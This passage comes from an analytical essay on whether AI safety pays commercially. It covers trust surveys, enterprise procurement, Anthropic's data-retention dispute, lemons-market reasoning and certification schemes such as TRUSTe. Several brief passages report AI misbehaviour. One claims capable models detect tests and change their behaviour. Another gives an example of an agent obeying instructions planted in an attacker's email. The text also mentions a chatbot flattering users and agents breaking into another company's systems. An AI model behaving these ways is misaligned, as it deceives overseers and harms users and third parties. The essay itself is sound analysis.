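Another approach is to compare one person's views of several technologies. In *Ready for What?*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026) asked 982 people to rate up to 17 challenges for AI and robotics, from medical diagnostics to robot chefs. When people trusted a technology one point more than their own average, on a five-point scale, they rated readiness for it about 0.15 points higher. Confidence, meaning how capable or comfortable a person feels dealing with a technology, had a slightly larger coefficient of 0.20. Because each person is compared only with themselves, a generally cheerful outlook or a technical education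 cannot explain these results.

In this study, "readiness" meant whether participants thought the community had the resources and preparation to deal with each challenge. Wang and colleagues point out that this differs from willingness to adopt, since a person may be willing to use an AI system while thinking her community is badly prepared for it. They also warn against reading the relationship as cause and effect, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting and a good impression of robot chefs could raise every score at once. The study is therefore better evidence of which attitudes go together than of what people buy.

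Usage records could answer the question much better. A provider could show a trust-building feature to half its users, chosen at random, and count how many in each half come back over the next three months. Li and Aral observe that only the search companies can run such tests on real searches, and doubt that the companies would publish the results. Published figures, such as the rise from 33% to 49% that Pew reported, show how many people use chatbots, but not how many more would use them if they trusted them.

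### Trying, relying and handing over control

People can distrust AI and still use it sensibly if its mistakes cost little. Suppose an AI saves a woman $5 worth of time on each task it does. If it drafts a letter badly, she notices and rewrites it, which costs her $10. The AI is worth using if it fails less than half the time, because the break-even failure rate is the benefit divided by the cost of a failure ($5 ÷ $10). If it instead pays her bills, and a failure sends a stranger $2,000 that she can't get back, the break-even rate is one in 400.

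Suppose someone expects an AI to get one task in ten wrong. She would tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it, but she could still reasonably let it draft her letters, though not pay her bills. On this reasoning, trust should matter little for trying AI, more for relying on it, and most for letting it act with money or accounts. Many people could then distrust AI and still use it, provided they mostly use it for tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to spot.

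Trying AI takes very little trust. Of the employees who used AI in the 47-country survey, 70% used free public tools, so they could test whether one helped without paying for it. People who refuse to use chatbots may still read AI answers when they search the web, including about their symptoms. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google from seven countries. AI answers appeared for 42% of the queries from the United States and for 51% of health queries across all seven countries.

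Fewer people rely on AI for something important than use it to look up information. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, according to The Next Web. Labow reports that before the 2026 US midterm elections, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for.

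These figures would fit the idea that trust matters more as the stakes rise, but they could also reflect how often people need each kind of help. Most people look something up every day, while many go months without needing medical advice. A voter who has supported the same party for thirty years has no use for an AI's recommendation, however much she trusts it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find people who had a medical question but didn't take it to a chatbot, and ask them why.

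High stakes do not always lower trust, either. Gillespie and colleagues found that health care was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries. Overall, 52% of people were willing to trust AI in health care, compared with 42% in human resources, such as hiring. They suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnoses and already trust medical staff. A patient may accept an AI's reading of her scan because a doctor endorses it, but her trust in the doctor is a poor guide to whether she would rely on a chatbot at home.

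Wang and colleagues also examined whether trust mattered more in some fields than in others. In medicine, trust seemed more closely linked to readiness than confidence was, whereas in manufacturing and hospitality confidence had the closer link. This would fit the idea that trust matters most where errors are dangerous, but the difference within medicine was small enough to be due to chance.

Letting an AI act with one's own money should be the hardest test of trust, since the AI may do damage before anyone can check its work. None of the surveys and experiments above put participants in that position. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment, for example, received a fixed $2.40 whether or not they believed a wrong answer. A better study would give people an agent, a real account and a choice of how much control to hand over, and measure how that choice varied with their trust.

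The provider can also win a wary customer without persuading her that the agent is reliable. If it limits each payment to $40, the break-even failure rate for the woman above rises from one in 400 to one in eight, so she can reasonably use an agent she expects to fail one time in ten. Asking her to confirm each payment would also help, though it would use up some of the time she hoped to save. Both are safety features that make the product easier to sell, but they protect her, not outsiders the agent might harm. If her bank promises to refund any mistaken payment, she hardly needs to trust the agent, but the bank has to decide whether the agent is reliable enough to cover.

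## How organisations decide whether to buy

A person can try a free chatbot without anyone's permission, but a bank that wants an AI agent has to satisfy its security team, its lawyers and its regulator, any of whom can stop the purchase. If distrust reduces sales anywhere, it should reduce them among organisations like this, which employ people to look for problems with a purchase.

### From the questionnaire to the contract

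The bank usually begins with a security questionnaire, which asks how the provider encrypts data, which other companies handle that data and how soon the provider would report a security breach. The provider vouches for most of the answers itself, though it may attach a certificate from an outside auditor, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The bank can reject a provider with poor answers before anyone there has tried its model.

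Buyers also consider data retention, which is how long the provider keeps users' prompts and the model's answers. Some providers offer *zero data retention*, meaning they keep neither. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to find out exactly what "zero" covers, because a provider may discard conversations and still keep logs or safety warnings about them. She also suggests asking whether any person can read the content, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' laws apply to the servers.

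A buyer's lawyers check whether its existing commitments allow the deal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 business customers told the company about this stage. A firm that adds a supplier to hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update their contracts, however careful the supplier is. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so they want their own trained staff, rather than the provider's, to review any conversation that looks suspicious.

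If the lawyers agree, the bank runs a pilot, perhaps at two branches for six weeks. It can count the minutes saved and the mistakes that staff notice, but rare faults may not appear. The bank deals with those mainly by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can make payments of up to $200 each without staff approval, and at most 100 payments an hour. If staff would notice a fault within three hours, one failure can cost the bank at most $60,000 ($200 × 100 × 3).

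Such limits also make a safer agent worth less to the bank. If a rival's agent never failed but cost $500,000 more a year, it would pay for itself only if the bank otherwise expected more than eight of those $60,000 losses a year.

The contract settles who pays if something goes wrong. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, if a bank pays $2 million a year and a failure costs it $30 million, it recovers at most about $2 million. The bank therefore has a strong reason to check safety before it signs, and the provider has less reason to worry about failures afterwards.

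A buyer may also want a promise that the model it tested is the model it will get. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to make the model worse at helping to develop rival AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon agreed to disclose the restriction, but a security team that had spent weeks testing a model would be unlikely to welcome hidden limits on what the model can do.

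Nearly all of these checks protect the bank's own data, money and legal position. Unless a regulator requires it, nobody in the process has the job of asking about harm to outsiders.

### What slows AI projects

Companies that sell advice or certification publish many of the surveys about what holds businesses back from adopting AI, and they gain if the obstacles look serious. The advisory firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. According to its *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

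A safer and more secure product would help with both, so the survey gives premise 1 some support. But a company that reports a challenge may still buy. If it worries about hallucinations, for example, it may buy the model and pay someone to check the output, which raises its own costs but doesn't lose the provider a sale.

*Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% have an AI governance programme. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 37% had a failure and still have no programme. That could mean that most failures are too small to bother with, since the 75% figure alone doesn't distinguish a wrong number in a draft from a leak of customer records. It could also mean that organisations are slow to learn, an interpretation that favours BSI's business, which includes selling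 audits and certification for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

Failures do not seem to have put business leaders off AI. BSI polled 1,287 of them across nine markets and found that the share who called AI crucial to their organisation's growth had risen from 59% a year earlier. Almost three-quarters were confident in the training their staff received on using AI output, though BSI points out that it didn't ask the staff, who may see it differently.

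Cost also holds some buyers back, and a provider can't fix that by making its product safer. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Extra testing and monitoring cost money, and a provider may find it harder to pass that cost on to customers who are worried about spending.

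### Bans by employers and governments

A ban is better evidence than a survey answer, because the organisation gives up something it could have used. In 2023 Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. In February 2025 the Australian government banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. Willing reported that in 2026 Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping conversations for 30 days.

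All three organisations worried about where their own information would go. Microsoft may also have had other motives, since it invests in Anthropic, competes with it and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

Staff do not always follow their organisation's decisions about which AI tools to use. BSI found business leaders who admitted using unapproved tools because the tools helped them meet deadlines. A provider may therefore lose the official contract but still be used by some staff, without any of the protections that the security team would have negotiated.

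Governments can also remove a product that customers want. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, but argued that the technique found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Because it could not comply any other way, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. According to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026), Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of Fable sales because a regulator, rather than its customers, distrusted the product.

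A government that buys AI for its own use may even object that the supplier is too cautious. The US defence department fell out with Anthropic because the department wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, while the company wanted stricter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Why businesses buy from Anthropic

Many businesses pay Anthropic, so their reasons for choosing it matter to premise 1. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports the main figures: nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay $100,000.

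*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors businesses choose Claude because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. Anthropic also advertises that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than the previous model. Dario Amodei had earlier told Fortune that Anthropic found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

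The main rival explanation, which Kahn's reporting supports, is that customers chose Anthropic for coding. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes and tests software, as a research preview in February 2025. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes its success with businesses to its ability to reason through many steps of software development, but adds that some have since cut back because of the cost. Axios, using data from the corporate card issuer Ramp, reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in number of business customers by April 2026.

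Spending patterns fit the coding explanation. Rijo found in the prospectus that people who use Claude's business plan without writing code spend an average of less than $75 a month each. At that rate, a company would need more than 1,100 such users to spend $1 million a year, so many of the biggest customers probably use Claude for software. But it would need only about 110 to spend $100,000 a year, so half of the Fortune 500 could be paying that much for ordinary office work.

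Convenience may also explain some of the sales. Fried notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that already keeps its data with one of these companies may avoid some of the work of approving a new supplier.

The safety and coding explanations overlap, because a coding agent that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and bad at its job. Amodei's word "reliability" covers both. A software team that chooses Claude because it makes fewer destructive mistakes is buying a kind of safety, though one that mainly benefits the team itself.

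One way to separate the explanations is to watch what happens when rivals' models improve. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to users disliking several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, but also to one of Anthropic's own safeguards. If Mowshowitz is right about the models, customers were responding to performance, and a reputation for safety did not fully make up for weaker models.

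### Whether the Fable retention rule cost Anthropic sales

From June 9, 2026, any business using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep its conversations for 30 days, even if the business had zero data retention for other Claude models. Anthropic exempted its consumer plans only because it already stored those conversations.

Anthropic wanted the records so it could detect misuse spread across many sessions and accounts. An attacker might use one account to look for flaws in a hospital's software and another to write code that exploits one of them, and each request alone could pass for ordinary security work. Some of the misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, so the rule gave those customers some protection. But much of the benefit would go to third parties such as the hospital, while the customers lost confidentiality.

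Stratechery, a business newsletter, suspected a commercial motive. Records of real use are valuable for training models. Anthropic had promised not to train on these records but had not put them out of its own reach, for example by storing them with a third party. The newsletter predicted that if Anthropic did not lose a significant number of customers, it would probably start using the data before long.

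Customers objected to the data-retention rule. Willing reported that banks, health-care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models, because storing proprietary data would break their privacy rules. In August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' conversations. Anthropic gave way in early September, less than three months after the rule took effect, and announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated monitoring still looks for misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called zero retention and price the big win for customers in that month's release, ahead of the models' better performance.

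Buyers refused a product over how it handled their data, and two competing providers responded by redesigning their systems while keeping the monitoring. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for premise 1. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep their records on their own servers. Anthropic's announcement quotes one customer as saying that the new system lets it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it could not before. Anthropic is the seller, but the quotation fits what buyers had been asking for.

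The revenue lost to the original rule is much harder to estimate. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for July to September. Mowshowitz, working from a slightly lower figure, calculated growth of 45% over the previous quarter, which he called "not good growth" by Anthropic's standards. He named the retention rule as one cause, along with the unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer.

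The dates do not show whether the rule put buyers off. Fable 5 was available for only about three days of the second quarter and returned on the first day of the third, so the third quarter should have gained from it. Growth slowed instead, in a quarter when the rule was in force for about two months. The rule may have put buyers off, but the company had also just added about $5 billion to its quarterly revenue and could have slowed simply because it could not keep growing at its earlier rate.

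A law firm that rejected the retention rule could keep using an older Claude model with zero retention, so not every lost Fable sale was a loss to Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly to $5 billion spent on short-term computing power. The retention rule very probably lost Anthropic some sales, but the public figures don't isolate that effect from everything else that happened that summer.

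The retreat may also have reduced safety. While the new system was being built, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention, although Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored records. Under the new system, the customer decides how to respond to a warning, which works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password but less well if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse.

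Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe that much of it comes from distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop those customers, because they are using Claude to build competing models, but it has less commercial reason to turn away customers who use Claude for fraud.

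## Whether buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one

A bank can use questionnaires and pilots to learn more about how safe a product is, but a shop with six employees has no security team to run them. If buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, a provider that spends money on safety can't charge more for its product, even if every buyer would pay extra for safety.

### How unsafe products can drive out safe ones

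Suppose many companies sell AI agents that pay small firms' bills. Half the companies sell a safe agent, which costs $80 a month to run and is worth $100 a month to a buyer. The other half sell an unsafe agent, which costs $30 a month to run but is worth only $40, because it sometimes pays the wrong people. Buyers know these figures but can't tell the two agents apart.

An agent chosen at random is worth $70 on average (half of $100 plus half of $40), so buyers will pay at most $70. At that price, safe sellers would lose $10 a month on every customer, so they leave the market. Buyers then realize that only unsafe agents remain and won't pay more than $40. Many of them would rather have paid $90 for a safe agent, and safe sellers would have accepted, but the sellers couldn't prove that their agents were safe.

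*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes this argument about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In its model, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The cars on sale are then worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

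Sellers of safe payment agents would stay in the market if at least two-thirds of the agents were safe, because the average agent would then be worth $80. But an AI company, unlike the owner of a used car, chooses how safe to make its product. As long as safe and unsafe agents sell at the same price, a safe seller can earn $50 a month more per customer by switching to the unsafe kind. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. For example, a careful chatbot company that improves the public's opinion of AI shares the benefit with its careless rivals.

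People seem to assume middling quality when they have no other information. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people about an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without any label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. They trusted the unlabelled products as much as those with the intermediate label. They also said they would pay more for a higher level, but the purchases were hypothetical.

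*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how people behave in an artificial market where some of the AI systems are lemons, or low-quality products. Over ten rounds, participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Without any information about the systems, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

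Buyers in Akerlof's model would leave a market full of lemons, but these participants kept delegating even when it made their results worse. If real buyers behave the same way, people could keep buying unsafe AI products even when they would do better without them. That would also fit the surveys in which people use AI while saying they distrust it.

### What a reputation can reveal

Repeated use is the simplest answer to Akerlof's problem. Unlike the owner of a used car, who sells it once, a model provider hopes to sell to the same customers next year. There are also only a few leading providers, so buyers can share their experiences of each one. A provider whose product keeps failing should therefore lose business.

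Using a product is a good way to discover its common faults. If a shop makes 10,000 payments a year and its AI agent gets one in a hundred wrong, the shop will almost certainly find out within a month. Suppose that one agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 payments and a rival's agent once in 100,000. The shop has a 37% chance of getting through the year without a serious error with the first agent, and a 90% chance with the second. After a year without a serious error, the owner still couldn't be confident about which agent she had.

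AI products also change faster than their reputations. A provider may replace its model several times a year, and customers' good experiences with the old one help sell the new one. For example, users who had liked ChatGPT for months had no warning that the April 2025 update would cause it to flatter them.

Erlei and colleagues found that participants learned only a little over the ten rounds. But their experiment made it hard for reputation to work, because it imitated a market so large that a bad experience with one system hardly helps with the next choice. By contrast, a customer who has had trouble with an agent from a well-known provider can avoid that provider.

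### Why publishing test results can hurt an honest company

A safe seller could instead publish evidence, which in theory solves the whole problem. If safe sellers could prove their agents' safety at no cost, they would do so and charge $100, and buyers would conclude that any seller who published no proof was selling an unsafe agent. Economists call this "unravelling".

According to the research that Erlei and colleagues review, unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Sellers publicise good results and delay or bury bad ones, or describe their products in ways too complicated for most buyers to follow. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) add in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies may be tempted to overstate both their systems' performance and their commitment to responsible development. Outsiders have trouble checking these claims because the companies limit access to their systems,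 commonly citing trade secrets, privacy or security.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a paper for the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure can harm the company that discloses. A provider that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, rivals and people who want to sue it a "roadmap" to them. If the provider has written down a risk and not fixed it, the document may hurt it more than silence would have.

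For example, a provider might publish that its agent pays the wrong person once in 50,000 transfers. A customer who loses money can quote that figure in court, and a rival's salespeople can quote it to banks they want as customers. The rival's agent may fail five times as often, but the rival has never published its error rate. It may even have avoided measuring it, since a company can't be made to hand over results it doesn't have.

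Disclosure also has some legal advantages, because a customer who knew about a fault will find it harder to claim that the company hid it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the costs fall mainly on the honest company, but they don't measure how often this happens.

An experiment with 2,610 people suggests that warning users about a product's fault can lose a provider some customers while doing little to protect the rest. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants used a flattering AI with either no label or one of three labels. A plain notice that they were dealing with AI made no detectable difference. A warning that the AI was sycophantic lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. But the warnings had little effect on how much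 the AI's advice swayed them.

Partial information can still help buyers. In some versions of their market, Erlei and colleagues showed participants each system's accuracy but hid the quality of its data, which determined how well it would cope with new cases. People used the accuracy scores to avoid many of the lemons, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons. The scores helped less when lemons dominated the market.

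Showing the scores helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more. Even participants who saw everything delegated only 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have earned. Disclosure therefore looks like a better way for a careful provider to take customers from careless rivals than to win over people who avoid AI.

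### Testing the model is not testing the product

Accurate published results may also mislead buyers. Most tests examine a model before release, but a bank's customers use a finished service built on it. The bank could use the model to draft letters for staff to check or to move money unsupervised, and the model's score on a standard test would be the same either way. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that safety depends on who uses a system, what it can access and who supervises it, none of which a test of the model alone can fully capture.

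They also point out that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a good score may show only how a model behaves in tests. Testing before release can also miss uses that customers find later and some harms that build up over weeks, such as the flattering chatbot's effect on its users' social lives.

A buyer can reasonably treat a bad test result as a warning, since a model that leaks files in testing will probably leak them in use. A good result is weaker evidence, because the company deploying the model may connect it to tools the testers never tried.

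### Ratings by outsiders

Buyers might trust an independent rating more than a provider's own figures. Erlei and colleagues describe evidence from other markets. Restaurants improved their practices when they had to display hygiene grades, and diners moved towards those with better grades. Public report cards for health care also affected patients' choices, but some providers responded by avoiding the patients most likely to worsen their results. AI companies could similarly improve their grades by concentrating on whatever the raters measure.

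Papakonstantinou and colleagues assessed ten schemes for governing or testing AI, including laws, voluntary frameworks, benchmarks and labels. They judged that six gave the market no usable signal of which products to trust, three gave a partial one, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gave a strong one. They put ISO/IEC 42001 among the six, which seems harsh because providers already show that certificate to business buyers. The judgement is fairer for consumers, few of whom will have heard of the certificate. Because the certificate covers how a company manages AI, buyers also can't use it to compare two models.

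Investors could reward safe companies even if customers can't recognise them, because cheaper funding would help pay for the extra testing. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners reported by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. But only 27% thought they had enough expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

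On those figures, about 41 of the 56 believed that responsible companies do better, while about eight thought they themselves were good at assessing the risks. Most are therefore unlikely to have formed that belief by comparing safe companies with unsafe ones. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by the survey's research lead, explains their reasoning that responsible companies avoid expensive incidents and win customers. This reasoning is the commercial case itself, so the survey shows that investors accept the case but doesn't show that it is true.

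The sample may also over-represent investors who favour responsible investment. All three organisations behind the survey promote it, and investors who agree with them may have been more likely to answer. The investment group Reframe Venture ran the survey from September 2025 to February 2026 with ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). This bias is less likely to explain the low marks that the investors gave themselves, because investors with less interest in the subject probably know even less about it.

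### A certificate that unsafe sellers can also get

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification as the remedy. Whether it works depends on how many unsafe products are certified. Suppose sellers of payment agents can apply for a free certificate. Every safe seller gets one, but the certifier also mistakenly approves some unsafe sellers.

| Share of unsafe sellers with the certificate | Share of certified agents that are safe | Most a buyer will pay for a certified agent | Monthly profit of a safe seller | Monthly profit of a certified unsafe seller |
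|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100 | $20 | – |
| A quarter | 80% | $88 | $8 | $58 |
| Half | 67% | $80 | $0 | $50 |
| All | 50% | $70 | A loss of $10 | $40 |

If half of the unsafe sellers get the certificate, a certified agent is worth only $80, which just covers a safe seller's costs. A fee of even $1 a month would then drive the safe sellers out. Unsafe sellers have much more to gain from the certificate. They earn $50 a month per customer with it, but at most $10 without it, because buyers then know their agents are unsafe. So they will try hard to get it, and may choose the most lenient certifier.

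Something like this seems to have happened with websites. In the 2000s the best-known certifier of online privacy was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on the sites of Microsoft and eBay. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware.

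In Edelman's data, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites, so a visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

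Edelman blames weak checking and bad incentives. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and it earned its fees, up to $7,999 a year, from the sites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require a single site to change anything as a result. The seal's reputation came from its respectable early members. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554 were. (Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.)

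TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Its standard was strict on privacy but didn't forbid a site to send hundreds of emails. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His result held when he compared only the more complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

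BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage could be due to chance. But its approvals were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Certifiers of AI could also have to choose between checking products thoroughly and checking many of them.

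### Whether people believe AI labels

TRUSTe could sell an unreliable seal because some visitors believed it. Experiments suggest that many people would also believe a label on an AI system. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with imaginary AI systems and a made-up "trustworthy AI" label. The largest had 846 participants, in a sample chosen to resemble the British population. Half saw a system with the label and read that experts had checked it. They rated their intention to use it at 4.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.40 among those who saw the same system without the label.

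The label also made people less willing to use a competing system without one. All participants then rated a second system, which had no label. Those who had already seen a labelled system rated their intention to use the second at 3.03, against 3.32 for the others. A provider would therefore have good reason to want such a label, and so would its rivals. If the certifier were strict, providers would have to make their products safer to get the label, and competition would start to reward safety.

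The label in De Almeida and colleagues' experiments certified nothing, because neither the systems nor the expert panel existed. The increase in trust came entirely from the picture and the explanation. A label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, although there was no more evidence behind it. The experiments show that a certification label could raise trust, but whether people would then trust safer products more depends on the certifier.

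Other experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted verification, but they found seals for it the hardest to understand. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels, which also suggests that the issuer matters.

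*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, describes one possible reason for the mixed results. A label may raise trust in a product only up to a tipping point, and add nothing if people already consider the product trustworthy. If so, an obscure company gains more from a label than a respected one does, which may help to explain why the owners of so many dubious websites wanted TRUSTe's label.

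OwnYourAI, a vendor summarising academic research, reports that users lose more trust in an unreliable AI system if it is certified, because the certificate raised their expectations. This would discourage providers from seeking certificates they don't deserve, but only where users notice the failure. It might also hurt honest providers who hold the same certificate, if users blame it for the failure.

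Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certifier that is independent of the AI industry and monitors products after release. They accept that the industry could capture it, so they ask for public oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach the same verdicts. They also want the higher grades to require proof that a product benefits people. That could weaken the safety signal, because buyers already look for useful products, and a high grade might go to a product that is very useful but only ordinarily safe.

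They concede that even a reliable certificate may achieve little if buyers care more about price, convenience or brand. They propose making certification part of decisions that companies can't avoid, for example through purchasing rules and insurance. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how securely a company handles customers' data, spread this way when business buyers began to demand it.

### Buyers who run their own tests

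Large buyers such as banks can run their own tests instead of relying on labels. Small buyers may benefit from those tests too. Training a separate model for each customer would be expensive, so a provider that fixes a fault to win a bank's contract will often fix it for smaller customers as well. A few demanding customers could then do much of the checking that the used-car buyers in Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" couldn't do for themselves.

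Other customers benefit from a bank's safety demands only when the fix is in the model itself. A bank may also negotiate safeguards outside the model, such as human approval of large payments or monitoring by its own staff, but a shop that buys the standard version doesn't get them. Banks also test mainly for failures that would hurt banks, so a model could pass all their tests and still give dangerous advice to a lonely teenager.

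Even a bank would find it difficult to test for rare faults. As a rule of thumb, a tester who finds no fault in *n* random cases can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in *n*. To show that an agent makes a serious error less than once in a thousand conversations, the bank needs to check 3,000 and find no serious errors. If checking each conversation costs $2 in staff time, the test costs $6,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the bank would need three million error-free conversations and $6 million, which is more than most contracts would justify.

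The provider is much better placed to find such a fault because it can combine records from all its customers, where their contracts let it keep them. A provider with a thousand customers may see the fault every week, even if each customer sees it only once in twenty years. The information gap is therefore widest for rare faults, which include some of the most harmful. An outside certifier could narrow the gap if providers had to share those records. A certifier that only tests the model before release, like the bank, would see too few cases to find rare faults reliably.

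Random testing is even less informative about security, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. A law firm's agent might read three million ordinary emails without trouble and then obey instructions in one an attacker wrote. The firm might notice that its own files were missing, but it might never hear about harm to someone outside the firm, and so would keep recommending the product.

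## What a failure costs the company responsible

A provider might still prevent harm that its customers never hear about if it expected to pay for that harm in the end. Premise 3 is that companies bear the cost of their failures. They could lose business, because customers leave or a government shuts them out of a market, or they could have to compensate the people they hurt.

### What four failures did to business

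| Company and failure | Access to markets | Use and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: a robotaxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspends its permits, and it stops driverless rides everywhere | Its owner gives up the robotaxi business in December 2024 |
| Waymo: robotaxis enter freeway construction zones, 2026 | California bars it from freeways, and it pauses freeway rides elsewhere | City rides continue |
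| xAI: Grok makes sexualised images of real people, early 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok for a few weeks | It raises $20 billion while the images are spreading |
| OpenAI: its agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | It keeps all its markets | Revenue grows by nearly half in the quarter |

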